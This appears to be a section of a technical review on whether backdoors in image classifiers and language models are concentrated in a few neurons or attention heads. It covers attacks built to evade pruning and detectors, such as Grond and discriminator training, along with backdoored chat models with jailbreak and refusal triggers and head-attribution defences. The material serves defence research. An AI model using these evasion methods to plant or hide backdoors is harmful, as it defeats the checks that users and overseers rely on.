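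Surviving Fine-Pruning does not prove that a backdoor is spread through the network. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning both to their handcrafted backdoors and to backdoors made by ordinary poisoning with four different triggers. The ordinary backdoors kept success rates of 93% to 98%, compared with 81% to 90% for the handcrafted ones. Yet Wu and Wang removed ordinary patch backdoors from networks trained on the same dataset by pruning about 5% of the neurons.

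Researchers who publish a new attack know the trigger, so they can avoid this ambiguity. They can prune neurons in order of trigger-activated change, as Xu and colleagues did for ten existing attacks, and report attack success and clean accuracy at every step. The test is more interesting when an attack, like Grond, is designed to make it fail.

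## Attacks designed to spread a backdoor across many neurons

An attacker who controls training can try to keep a backdoor from concentrating in the few neurons that a defender would remove. Researchers have tried this in at least three ways. A backdoor that survives a defence may be spread across many neurons, but it may also be entangled with the normal task or merely hidden from the measure the defender uses.

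The word "distributed" adds to the confusion. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses it for attacks that put the signal into several layers, or into overall properties of an image such as its style, instead of a small group of pixels or individual neurons. But a trigger that covers the whole image doesn't necessarily produce a backdoor that occupies many neurons. The Blend trigger changes the whole image, yet Wu and Wang stopped the attack by pruning a small share of the neurons.

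### Moving the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use

Liu and colleagues designed the pruning-aware attack in 2018 to defeat their own method of pruning dormant neurons. The attacker removes the neurons that the normal task hardly uses, so the network has to learn the backdoor with neurons that clean inputs also activate. Before handing over the network, the attacker puts the removed neurons back as dormant decoys. A defender who prunes dormant neurons removes the decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact.

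This attack concentrates a backdoor instead of spreading it. In the face-recognition network, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images, more than in the network with an ordinary backdoor. The remaining channels handled both normal recognition and the backdoor. The active share was about 15% in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network.

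The attacker gave up little performance in return. For face and speech recognition, clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the ordinary backdoored network's, and attack success was almost unchanged. For traffic signs, clean accuracy was about three points lower, and attack success fell from 99% to 90%.

Pruning now did much more damage to clean accuracy. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary version. By the time the face-recognition backdoor weakened, clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

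One neuron can serve both tasks because later layers can respond to how strongly it fires. Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 3 on ordinary faces and 9 when the sunglasses appear. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts 5 from that output and replaces negative results with zero, it outputs 0 for ordinary faces and 4 for the sunglasses. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a trigger could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

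In this example, the backdoor is entangled in one layer but easy to separate in the next, because the later neuron responds only to the trigger. Removing that neuron would stop the backdoor without affecting recognition of ordinary faces. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, in order of activity on clean inputs. Their results are good evidence of entanglement in that layer, but a search that used the trigger, or looked at other layers, might have found a small set of neurons that could be removed to stop the backdoor.

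The shared neurons could also process clean inputs correctly without the backdoor. Pruning followed by retraining on clean data reduced attack success to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs, while clean accuracy either fell slightly or rose. Liu and colleagues argue that moving a backdoor into active neurons exposes it to retraining, because clean inputs then change those neurons' weights. The traffic-sign results fit this argument, since retraining without pruning left attack success at 92% for the ordinary backdoor and 42% for the pruning-aware one. In the speech network, however, the rates were 44% and 52%.

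### Hiding the difference between clean and triggered inputs

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered a defender who has reconstructed the trigger, compares each neuron's average output on clean and triggered images, and prunes the neurons with the largest differences. This ranking is similar to trigger-activated change (TAC). Tan and Shokri built one attack to defeat this ranking and another to defeat any method that looks for differences between clean and triggered activations.

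The narrower attack identifies the neurons that the defender would prune and trains the network to shrink their outputs while preserving their influence on later layers. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and a later neuron multiplies this output by 2, so the trigger contributes 10 to the later neuron's input. If the attacker divides the output by 1,000 and multiplies the later weight by 1,000, the trigger still contributes 10, but the defender measures a difference of only 0.005 between clean and triggered images.

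Tan and Shokri tested this on DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on German traffic signs with a white square as the trigger. Pruning removed an ordinary backdoor completely and lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. Pruning the altered network made clean accuracy collapse and attack success rise, because it removed neurons that competed with the backdoor's signal.

This backdoor is merely hidden from one measure. In the example, removing the neuron would still stop the payload, but the defender would remove it last. The same trick could defeat a ranking by TAC, which also measures how much a neuron changes but not what later layers do with the change. A defender could avoid the problem by ablating neurons and measuring the effect on the payload.

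The broader attack uses a discriminator, an extra network that exists only during training. It looks at the activations of one hidden layer and guesses whether the image contains the trigger. The main network trains to minimise

$$L(f(x), y) - \lambda\, L_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the classification error, with the attacker's label counted as correct for triggered images. $H(x)$ is the list of activations in the hidden layer, $D$ is the discriminator, $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones, and $L_D$ is the discriminator's error. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Because of the minus sign, the main network does better when the discriminator does worse. The discriminator meanwhile trains to reduce its own errors.

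The activations of triggered images can't have the same distribution as those of clean images from all classes combined. If they did, later layers would give both groups the same mixture of labels, and the backdoor wouldn't work. At most, the attack can make a triggered truck look like an ordinary member of the target class. For that to happen, the network must already have detected the trigger in an earlier layer, which the discriminator doesn't monitor.

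In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. After training with the discriminator, pruning removed the backdoor completely only when clean accuracy had fallen to 20%, twice the accuracy of guessing. The backdoor therefore shares neurons with the normal task in the layer that Tan and Shokri pruned. They didn't search the earlier layers, so the backdoor could still depend on a few neurons there, as in Wu and Wang's digit classifier.

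The attack also hid patterns that involve many neurons at once. Spectral Signatures, which looks for poisoned examples along the direction of greatest variation, left only 2.4% of the poisoned images in the training data of the ordinary VGG network. With the discriminator, it left 46.9%, and a new network trained on the remaining data gave the attacker's label to 97.3% of triggered images. The attack's success varied by dataset against another method, which groups activations into two clusters. A score of 1 means that the clusters separate clean and poisoned images perfectly, and a score of about 0 means that they do no better than chance. The score fell from 0.998 to 0.0006 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.997 to 0.642 on traffic signs.

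Tan and Shokri also found that pruning failed on two of their four combinations of network and dataset when the backdoor came from ordinary training, with no attempt to hide it. In the VGG network trained on traffic signs, clean accuracy dropped below 40% before pruning removed the backdoor, even though the defender had the actual trigger. This is some evidence against the claim that ordinary training localizes backdoors, but it is limited because the defender pruned one layer in one order. Wu and Wang later repaired a patch backdoor in a VGG network by pruning across the whole network.

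### Damping conspicuous neurons throughout training

Grond, published in 2025, goes further by adjusting neurons throughout the network. Xu and colleagues reason that ordinary backdoor training gives some neurons unusually large weights, which defenders can look for. After each pass through the training data, Grond calculates the measure from channel Lipschitz pruning, an upper bound on how much each channel can magnify changes in its input. If a channel's bound is unusually high for its layer, Grond replaces the channel's weights with the layer's average.

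Training then continues, and the network has to rebuild whatever it lost. If a channel stands out again, the attacker damps it again, so the process favours arrangements in which no channel does. Setting the weights to zero would have been simpler, but it kept the network from training properly.

In the earlier example, the backdoor's payload appears when its units supply a total signal of at least 5. If the attacker damps every unit that carries more than 1, the backdoor needs at least five units. Grond's actual limit is less strict because it depends on the rest of the layer, so a large group of moderately strong channels can escape damping. Grond also measures a channel's response to any change, so it damps neurons unrelated to the backdoor too.

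Like AdvDoor's, Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation that pushes images towards the target class. The attacker calculates it with a separate network trained on clean data and uses the same pattern for every image. During training, the attacker adds the pattern only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct.

Xu and colleagues applied the four pruning methods described earlier to ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

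| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success before pruning | Average attack success after pruning | Lowest attack success after pruning | Average clean accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.5% | 92.9% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 93.4% |

Even with 250 poisoned images, the backdoor kept an average success rate of about 87%, and the pruned networks remained accurate. Fine-Pruning raised attack success slightly at the two higher poisoning rates.

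These four methods don't use the trigger, so their failure alone would be weak evidence. The TAC test described earlier is more informative. Removing neurons with high TAC disabled ten common attacks and preserved clean accuracy, but with Grond it lowered clean accuracy. In the layer before the output, a model with an ordinary patch backdoor had some neurons with much higher TAC than the rest, while a model with Grond's backdoor had no comparable outliers.

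Xu and colleagues conclude that Grond spreads the backdoor over more neurons. The lack of outliers fits this conclusion, but the loss of accuracy is evidence of entanglement rather than spread. If the backdoor used many weak neurons that clean inputs didn't need, a defender could remove them all without losing accuracy. Xu and colleagues also don't report the smallest number of neurons whose removal would stop Grond.

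Ranking neurons by TAC could also miss those whose small changes have a large effect later in the network, as in Tan and Shokri's narrower attack. Grond makes this less likely because it damps unusually sensitive channels throughout the network. Its backdoor is best described as entangled in the layers where its neurons respond most strongly, and probably also spread across many neurons.

### What the detection results add

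Xu and colleagues also tested whether defenders could recognise a network with Grond's backdoor. They trained 20 networks at each of the three poisoning rates and ran five detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. No detector flagged more than five of the 20 networks at any rate, and two of the detectors never flagged any. At the lowest poisoning rate, the best detector flagged three.

Methods that look for triggered inputs did no better. One flagged every image with an ordinary patch but none with Grond's trigger, although it flagged about 10% of clean images at a 5% poisoning rate. Another flagged 24% of Grond's triggered images and 18% of clean ones at the same poisoning rate. At the lowest poisoning rate, the second method flagged clean images more often than triggered ones.

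Another method looks for poisoned examples in the training data. When 5% of the data contained the trigger, it found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. At 0.5%, it found 90 of 250 and wrongly flagged 6,738. Someone who buys a trained network normally can't use this method because they don't have the training data.

Xu and colleagues' explanation for this last failure concerns the trigger more than the number of neurons. The method trains a network with some randomly labelled clean images, which disrupts its ability to recognise ordinary features, and then looks for training examples that the network still labels correctly. A patch survives this disruption, but Grond's trigger uses ordinary features of the target class, so the disruption affects it too. Grond's use of these features also complicates the pruning results.

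### An added rule or an existing weakness

If Grond's trigger already pushes clean networks towards the target class, some of the apparent backdoor could be a weakness that existed before the attack. That weakness would be hard to prune because the network needs the features involved, and Grond would be weaker evidence about where in a network attackers can place a backdoor.

Applying the trigger to an unpoisoned network would show how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning. If the trigger worked 98% of the time in the poisoned network and 60% of the time in the unpoisoned one, poisoning would have added 38 percentage points. If it worked only 5% of the time in the unpoisoned network, poisoning would have added 93. Xu and colleagues don't report the trigger's success rate in an unpoisoned network.

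A related attack, described in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, combines the two sources. It plants a backdoor by changing weights along a direction that the network already depends on. Even without this change, its triggers can make the clean network give the attacker's label, but the change makes them more reliable.

For Grond, the best available evidence is indirect. One experiment kept the rest of the method but used different triggers, all limited to the same faint strength:

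| Trigger | Attack success before pruning | After channel Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Perturbation calculated separately for each image | 69.3% | 46.6% |
| Grond's single perturbation for all images | 98.0% | 87.9% |

The damping therefore doesn't make every trigger effective. But the random-noise result doesn't show that Grond's success came entirely from an existing weakness. The network could learn to recognise the poisoned images without the noise, because they all belonged to the target class. The Blend attack, which also uses random noise but mixes in more of it and changes the labels, succeeded 100% of the time before pruning. If Xu and colleagues drew new noise for each image, the network also had no fixed pattern to learn.

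Adversarial training provides evidence that the network learned something new. This method trains a network to classify images correctly despite perturbations calculated to mislead it. It raised ResNet18's accuracy on such images from 3.8% to 62.2%, yet Grond's trigger still succeeded 89.7% of the time. In a DenseNet, the trigger's success rate fell from 81.1% to 64.3%. If the trigger had relied only on a general weakness to such perturbations, adversarial training should have reduced its success more.

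Xu and colleagues tested AdvDoor with the same trigger and target class as Grond, but without damping. Channel Lipschitz pruning cut AdvDoor's success rate on ResNet18 from 100% to 6.1% and left clean accuracy at 89.2%. In that network, most of the trigger's effect came from channels that the normal task could largely do without. The pruning may also have removed some of the original weakness, because it targets sensitive channels whether or not an attacker created them.

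Training probably added a substantial rule to Grond's networks, but we can't quantify it without the missing test. The rule also had an unusual advantage because the trigger already resembled evidence for the target class. A bright patch in a corner lacks that advantage, so we can't infer from Grond's results how easily an attacker could spread a rule for an arbitrary trigger.

### Separating the trigger from the training method

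When Xu and colleagues removed only the damping, channel Lipschitz pruning could defeat the attack on ResNet18. With the damping, the attack still succeeded 87.9% of the time after the same pruning. So in this network, the resistance to pruning came from the training method rather than the choice of trigger.

The result was different on InceptionNeXt, the more recent convolutional network. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 96.6% of the time after pruning without damping and 96.9% with it. Damping mattered only against a repair that retrained the network. This pruning method had also worked poorly against ordinary backdoors in InceptionNeXt on the larger dataset, so it may be a poor test for that architecture.

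The labels seem to matter too. In another version of Grond, the attacker poisoned images from every class and relabelled them as the target. The three networks, trained with 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the data poisoned, all gave the attacker's label to every triggered image before pruning. After channel Lipschitz pruning, the attack's success rates were 100%, 41% and 97%, respectively. They did not rise or fall consistently with the amount of poisoned data, which suggests that results can vary a good deal between training runs. Xu and colleagues consider this version less robust because training on relabelled images leads the network to disregard ordinary features.

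The most useful experiment for studying localization added damping to other attacks. Damping increased the success of every attack tested after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The improvement was large for the patch attack, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend, but small for WaNet, IAD and Bpp. A patch trigger doesn't imitate features of the target class, so the patch attack's improvement is harder to explain by an existing weakness.

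Xu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that fainter triggers need more prominent features inside the network. If they are right, an attacker can't disguise every kind of backdoor equally well, and a backdoor is concentrated partly because of the features its trigger needs.

The improvement for patch attacks is the best evidence here that localization depends on the training method. But a backdoor that survives Adversarial Neuron Pruning could be spread across many neurons or carried by a few that the method misses. The method looks for neurons that are easy to disturb, and damping makes the most sensitive neurons less sensitive. The missing experiment is to damp a patch backdoor and then use the known trigger to choose which neurons to remove. If removing a small set still stopped the payload without harming clean accuracy, the damping would only have hidden the backdoor from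 the pruning method.

Grond also requires control of training. Xu and colleagues tried to replace the damping with changes to the data. To weaken the link between the trigger and the target, they added images from the other classes that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. When they added many such images, the attack stopped working even without a defence. In the most successful version, the trigger worked 90.8% of the time before channel Lipschitz pruning and 5.8% afterwards.

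This was only one attempt, and a better one may exist. But this result fits the moderate claim that ordinary training localizes backdoors unless someone prevents it.

### Larger networks and transformers

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. On the 200-class dataset, where Xu and colleagues used a larger version of InceptionNeXt, Grond's success rate was 94.1% before channel Lipschitz pruning and 93.8% afterwards. But AdvDoor, which has no damping, still succeeded 100% of the time after the same pruning, so Grond's result doesn't show that damping spread the backdoor.

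Xu and colleagues also tested Grond on ResNet101 and on four vision transformers with 85 million to 304 million parameters. Attention layers have no convolutional channels, so the researchers treated each attention head as a unit. They estimated how strongly each head could magnify its input and reduced the weights of the heads with the highest estimates.

Across these networks, attack success was 89% to 99.7% before any repair and at least 85% after each of three repairs that retrained the network. Xu and colleagues suspect that hiding a backdoor is easier in larger models. However, they used a stronger trigger for the transformers than for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and they report no version without damping for comparison. The transformers also had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 79% to 83% compared with ResNet18's 93%.

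The reported tests on these larger networks didn't involve pruning, so they don't show how many units carried the backdoor. The damping applied to attention heads but not to the blocks of ordinary neurons, where a compact backdoor could still form.

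## Attention heads and layers in backdoored language models

Most of the pruning experiments so far used image classifiers, where a patch only has to change one label. But a backdoored language model has to recognise a phrase, carry that information to later tokens, and then write a different kind of text, perhaps for many sentences. Researchers looking for these backdoors have mostly started with the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

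### Ranking heads by their effect on the payload

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned.

- Changed label: lines of verse around a news story make the model put the story in the wrong category.
- Fixed refusal: the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model refuse harmless requests with a set sentence.
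- Jailbreak: the word "SUDO", at a random place in the prompt, makes the model comply with harmful requests.

They then looked for the heads responsible:

1. Run the model on triggered prompts and average each head's output at the last token of the prompt. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt.
2. Run the model on prompts without the trigger, replace one head's output with its triggered average, and record how much more likely the payload becomes.
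3. Do this for every head, average the results over many prompts, and rank the heads.
4. Return to the triggered prompts, set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero, and measure attack success.
5. Add together the triggered averages of the top 32 heads. The sum is the "backdoor vector", which the researchers can add to the model's activations or subtract from them.

For a prompt $x$ and a payload $y'$ of $n$ tokens, the effect in step 2 is

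$$P(y' \mid x,\ a = \bar a)^{1/n} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/n},$$

where $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a$ is its triggered average. The $n$th root converts the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token, so that long payloads don't score close to zero just because they are long. Suppose a four-token payload has a probability of 0.0016 before the replacement and 0.0256 after it. The fourth roots are 0.2 and 0.4, so the head's effect is 0.2.

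One head in the 30th layer of Llama-2 had an effect of about that size on the fixed refusal. Most heads had almost no effect, so Yu and colleagues call backdoor heads sparse. But this ranking measures something close to sufficiency, because it identifies heads that promote the payload when the trigger is absent. Only the removals in step 4 test necessity, and their results can differ from the ranking. For example, removing the four top-ranked heads from Llama-2 left the fixed refusal working on every triggered prompt.

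### Removing 3% of the heads

According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3% of the heads is enough to reduce attack success by over 90%. The abstract of a later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim. The models have roughly 1,000 heads each, so 3% is about 32 heads. The paper's own results for each payload are less uniform:

| Model | Payload | Attack success with all heads | 8 heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | Relative fall after 32 |
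|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% | 90% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% | 31% |

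Only two of the six backdoors lost more than 90% of their success, both in Llama-2. The average fall was 54%.

The differences between payloads are more informative than the average. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned every model the same way, but the three backdoors in Llama-2 responded very differently to the removals. The jailbreak weakened to 60.94% after one removal and 42.58% after two. The changed label hardly weakened until some point between the eighth and sixteenth removals, much like the earlier example in which twelve units each carried a small share of the signal. The fixed refusal mostly survived all 32. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't concentrate every backdoor to the same degree. The trigger, payload and dataset all changed together, so we can't tell which made the difference.

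A small set of heads could still exist despite these failures. In Qwen2.5, the fixed refusal was more successful after 32 removals than after 16, so some of the additional heads may have been suppressing the payload. Searching for the best combination might work better than removing heads in order of their individual effects. The search might also need to include neurons, which this experiment left intact.

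### What counts as a repair

The three payloads also have different scoring rules. For the fixed refusal, an attack succeeds only if the reply contains the exact sentence from the training data, so a refusal in slightly different words counts as a repair. For the jailbreak, an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list of common refusals. The fall to 3.52% in Llama-2 is more convincing under this rule because gibberish would count as a successful attack, so the model must have gone back to using refusal phrases. It could also have started to refuse harmless requests. Yu and colleagues don't report how removing heads affects ordinary prompts, so their results are evidence about necessity but not separability.

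An independent reproduction filled part of this gap for the fixed refusal. On new triggered prompts, removing 32 heads left attack success at 65.23% in Llama-2 and 74.22% in Qwen2.5 under the original scoring rule. Another language model then sorted the replies into good answers, flawed answers, wrong answers and refusals. Its labels were about as accurate as a person's on a sample of 280 replies.

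Under the stricter scoring, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts. In 58 of the 256 replies, "I am sorry" had become some version of "We are sorry". The apparent improvement of more than 30 percentage points was almost entirely a change of wording. In Qwen2.5, removing heads brought back some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

Both models also began to refuse some harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger. In Qwen2.5, answers to ordinary prompts got worse after two removals, while attack success didn't fall noticeably until four. So for this payload, the top-ranked heads weren't necessary for the backdoor in Llama-2, and they weren't cleanly separable from normal behaviour in either model.

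### Adding and subtracting the backdoor vector

The backdoor vector seemed to work better than removing heads. When Yu and colleagues added it to the residual stream at one token in one layer, Llama-2 produced the payload on prompts without a trigger 48% to 85% of the time, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it on triggered prompts brought attack success below 5% for all three backdoors. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the chosen heads carry information about the backdoor.

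Results for Qwen2.5 varied more. Subtracting the vector eliminated the changed label but left the fixed refusal at 25% and the jailbreak at 55.86%. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen2.5's heads share some parameters. All these figures come from the layer that worked best in each test.

In Llama-2, removing the top 32 heads left the fixed refusal rate at 69.53%, while subtracting the sum of the same heads' average outputs left it at 4.69%. Subtraction may have had a larger effect partly because it overshoots. The summed vector includes contributions from heads in late layers, such as the one in the 30th, but it had its strongest effects when subtracted in early and middle layers. For example, if the heads have contributed 4 to the signal by the middle of the network and will have contributed 12 by the end, subtracting 12 in the middle changes the signal from 4 to −8, a value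 the model may never produce by itself.

The reproduction's results are consistent with this. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at the layer that best suppressed the exact refusal produced the same shorter refusal in 69.5% of replies. Subtracting it at an earlier layer produced about ten times as many good answers. Even at the best layer for good answers, Llama-2 answered only 30% of triggered prompts well, compared with an expected 66%. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%.

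### When one head seems to be enough

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report much larger effects from single heads. Their method makes a head pay equal attention to every earlier token instead of setting its output to zero, so the head still passes on information but can no longer select it. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with almost the same trigger phrase, "Current year 2024", but a different payload, which made the model begin its answer with "Aha". In the layers where the backdoor was most sensitive, disturbing one head reduced attack success by 40% on average.

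In one model, the effect of disturbing a head ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2%. If a few heads carried the trigger, disturbing them should matter much more than disturbing the others. In another model, backdoored through poisoned human feedback, the reduction averaged 97% across all the heads in both layer 5 and layer 11, so disturbing nearly any head in those layers stopped the payload.

If the model still answered ordinary prompts normally, this would be an extreme case of a localized backdoor, because removing any one of dozens of heads would repair the model. Alternatively, forcing a head in these layers to attend evenly may disrupt the model in general. Lin and colleagues report only attack success for these tests, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Yu and colleagues' contrasting result is a reason for caution, since zeroing the two top-ranked heads in Qwen2.5 had no effect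 on their fixed refusal.

Lin and colleagues ran these tests while developing a defence that plants new backdoors in a suspect model, then trains the model to respond normally to the new triggers. This training is meant to remove the unknown backdoor too. Planting new backdoors changed which layers were sensitive to the old trigger. In Qwen2.5, the most sensitive layer moved from 18 to 4. In the other model, the average effect of disturbing a head in layer 5 fell from 97% to 22%, while in layer 7 it rose from 19% to 96%.

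They conclude that the old and new backdoors came to share a pathway. However, their method tends to overwrite the old payload, so that the old trigger produces the new response. The old backdoor may therefore have been replaced rather than moved. In either case, knowing the trigger isn't enough to predict which layers matter, because later training can change that.

### Many heads attending to the same words

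Other evidence suggests that a trigger affects far more than a few heads. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2. For each head, they recorded the attention weight from every generated token to every prompt token. They compared the heads' patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions.

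The most similar 1% of pairs had a similarity of at least 0.89 to 0.93 on clean prompts, depending on the backdoor, and at least 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered prompts. Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads focus on the trigger and ignore the rest of the prompt because the trigger is such a simple cue for the payload.

If Jin and colleagues compared all the heads in Llama-2-7B with one another, at least a tenth of them attended in nearly the same way as some other head when the trigger was present. The model has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and 1% of those is about 5,238. A group of $n$ heads contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so that many pairs must involve at least 103 heads.

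This is evidence against strong selectivity, but it doesn't show how many heads the backdoor needs. Jin and colleagues also describe an earlier defence, PURE, which prunes heads whose attention concentrates on the trigger. They say it works mainly for single-word triggers, because a sentence trigger spreads the attention over many tokens. The form of the trigger may therefore affect how easily a defender can find the heads that matter, even if their number stays the same.

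### Pruning half of the model

Rather than looking for particular heads, Hughes and colleagues compared how well backdoors and general ability survive heavy pruning. After removing half of the attention heads or neuron blocks, they concluded that only the refusal backdoor is more compact than general ability. Calculating the relative falls shows how much this conclusion depends on the choice of scale:

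| Measure | Before pruning | After pruning | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of refusal backdoors | 21% | 7–10% | 52–67% |
| Success of sentiment backdoors | 46% | 26% | 43% |
| MMLU score | 0.58 | 0.44 | 24% |
| MMLU score above chance | 0.33 | 0.19 | 42% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. On raw scores, both backdoors declined by a larger share than general ability did, so neither looks as robust. When the score for guessing is subtracted, the declines in the sentiment backdoors and general ability are almost equal. The conclusion about sentiment is therefore reasonable only with that subtraction.

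The refusal backdoors declined faster on either scale, but this could have causes other than a compact circuit. A reply counts as harmful compliance only if it carries out the request. A damaged model may fail at this even when the trigger still stops it from refusing, whereas writing something negative takes less skill. Some of the original 21% may also have been unrelated to the trigger, since even the models with the strongest refusal backdoors in the benchmark complied with up to 45% of harmful requests without the trigger.

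When Hughes and colleagues instead removed half of the individual weights across the whole model, the success rate of the refusal backdoors fell by 90%, to about 2%. The exam score fell to about 0.30, which is 85% of the way from the original score to chance. The removal damaged general ability almost as much as it damaged the backdoors, so these results are weak evidence that refusal backdoors are localized.

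Hughes and colleagues also tried to train backdoors that would be harder for activation monitors to detect. The results were mixed and depended on the payload and the model.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

Yu and Hughes and their colleagues experimented on language models that were given backdoors after pretraining. Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon models whose two triggers, both Latin phrases, switch English text to French or German.

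Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether these backdoors use their own attention heads or the ones that normally control the output language. They ranked the heads in two ways:

- To find trigger heads, they compared English passages followed by the real trigger with the same passages followed by a fake Latin phrase of equal length. They inserted each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs, then measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became.
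- To find language heads, they left out the triggers and compared passages in the target language with passages in English. Again they inserted each head's average output from the first group into runs on the second.

They then compared the ten highest-ranked heads on each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share $X$ heads, the index is

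$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43 (six). Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The same language heads also tended to appear for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so they aren't a by-product of planting the backdoors.

We should expect some overlap with this payload, because a backdoor that makes a model write German has to use the parts of the model that produce German, regardless of where in the model it detects the trigger. Most of the trigger heads are in the upper layers, but in a separate test, information about the trigger came together in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. The overlap therefore probably reflects how the models produce the payload more than how they recognise the trigger.

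The effect of removing the shared heads depended on the language. For German, removing them made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. The German backdoor therefore depends on a few heads but is entangled with the processing of normal German, which depends on them too.

For French, removing the shared heads from the two larger models had almost no effect in either situation. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have redundant ways of producing it. The two backdoors have similar triggers and share models and pretraining, so the difference between them is further evidence that the payload influences which units a backdoor needs. A high rank also doesn't make a head necessary, since the 8-billion-parameter model had five heads on both its French lists and removing them had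 little effect.

### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They disrupted the trigger by replacing its tokens' initial activations with noise, then restored one component at a time to the value it had when the trigger was intact. To measure the effect, they used the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. If this difference is $D$, then

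$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{disrupted}}}{D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{disrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

For example, suppose $D$ is 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with it disrupted. If restoring one component raises $D$ to 3.1, that component recovers $4.0/6.4$, or about 62%, of the effect.

In the early layers, the signal was spread across many heads. Kulumba and colleagues tested 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and none recovered more than about 3%. The ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. In the last layer, restoring the block of neurons alone recovered about 62%. The attention heads in layer 17 recovered 22%, but the result varied so much between prompts that their role is unclear.

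How the model recognises the trigger may explain why the early stage involves so many heads. The three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and about 70% of the time when reversed. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens in those words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads may assemble different words and add the results to the residual stream, where the order of addition doesn't matter.

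So whether this backdoor looks concentrated depends on the layer, as it did in Wu and Wang's digit classifier. The early stage is spread out, but much of the final effect passes through one block. That block still contains thousands of neurons, and the model also uses it to turn ordinary French signals into French words.

The evidence that the backdoor is spread out in the early layers also has a weakness. Kulumba and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with common English words in place of noise. The results agreed closely from layer 7 onwards, but in layer 3, restoring the activations at the last trigger token recovered 47% of the effect with English words and only 1% with noise. Noise damages the inputs that the next few layers need to finish assembling the trigger. The measurements of individual heads in these early layers also used noise, so they may understate what each head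 contributes. Removing groups of these heads from an intact run would be a better test of how many the backdoor needs.

Once the early heads have assembled the trigger, the signal stays at the position of its last token. Disrupting that position in any layer removed roughly 95% or more of the French effect. This doesn't give a defender a single component to remove, because the position is a place in the text, not a unit of the network, and every layer writes to it. The model also predicts the next word from that position, so disrupting it can also turn the output into nonsense. To find something smaller to remove, Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations there into separate directions.

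## Neurons compared with directions in activation space

A backdoor can be spread over thousands of neurons and still occupy a single direction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and the trigger adds 8 along the direction that gives every neuron equal weight. For the direction to have length 1, each weight must be 1/64, so the trigger raises each neuron's activation by 8/64, or 0.125. If each activation normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, no neuron looks suspicious. Ranking the neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC) doesn't help if they all have about the same score.

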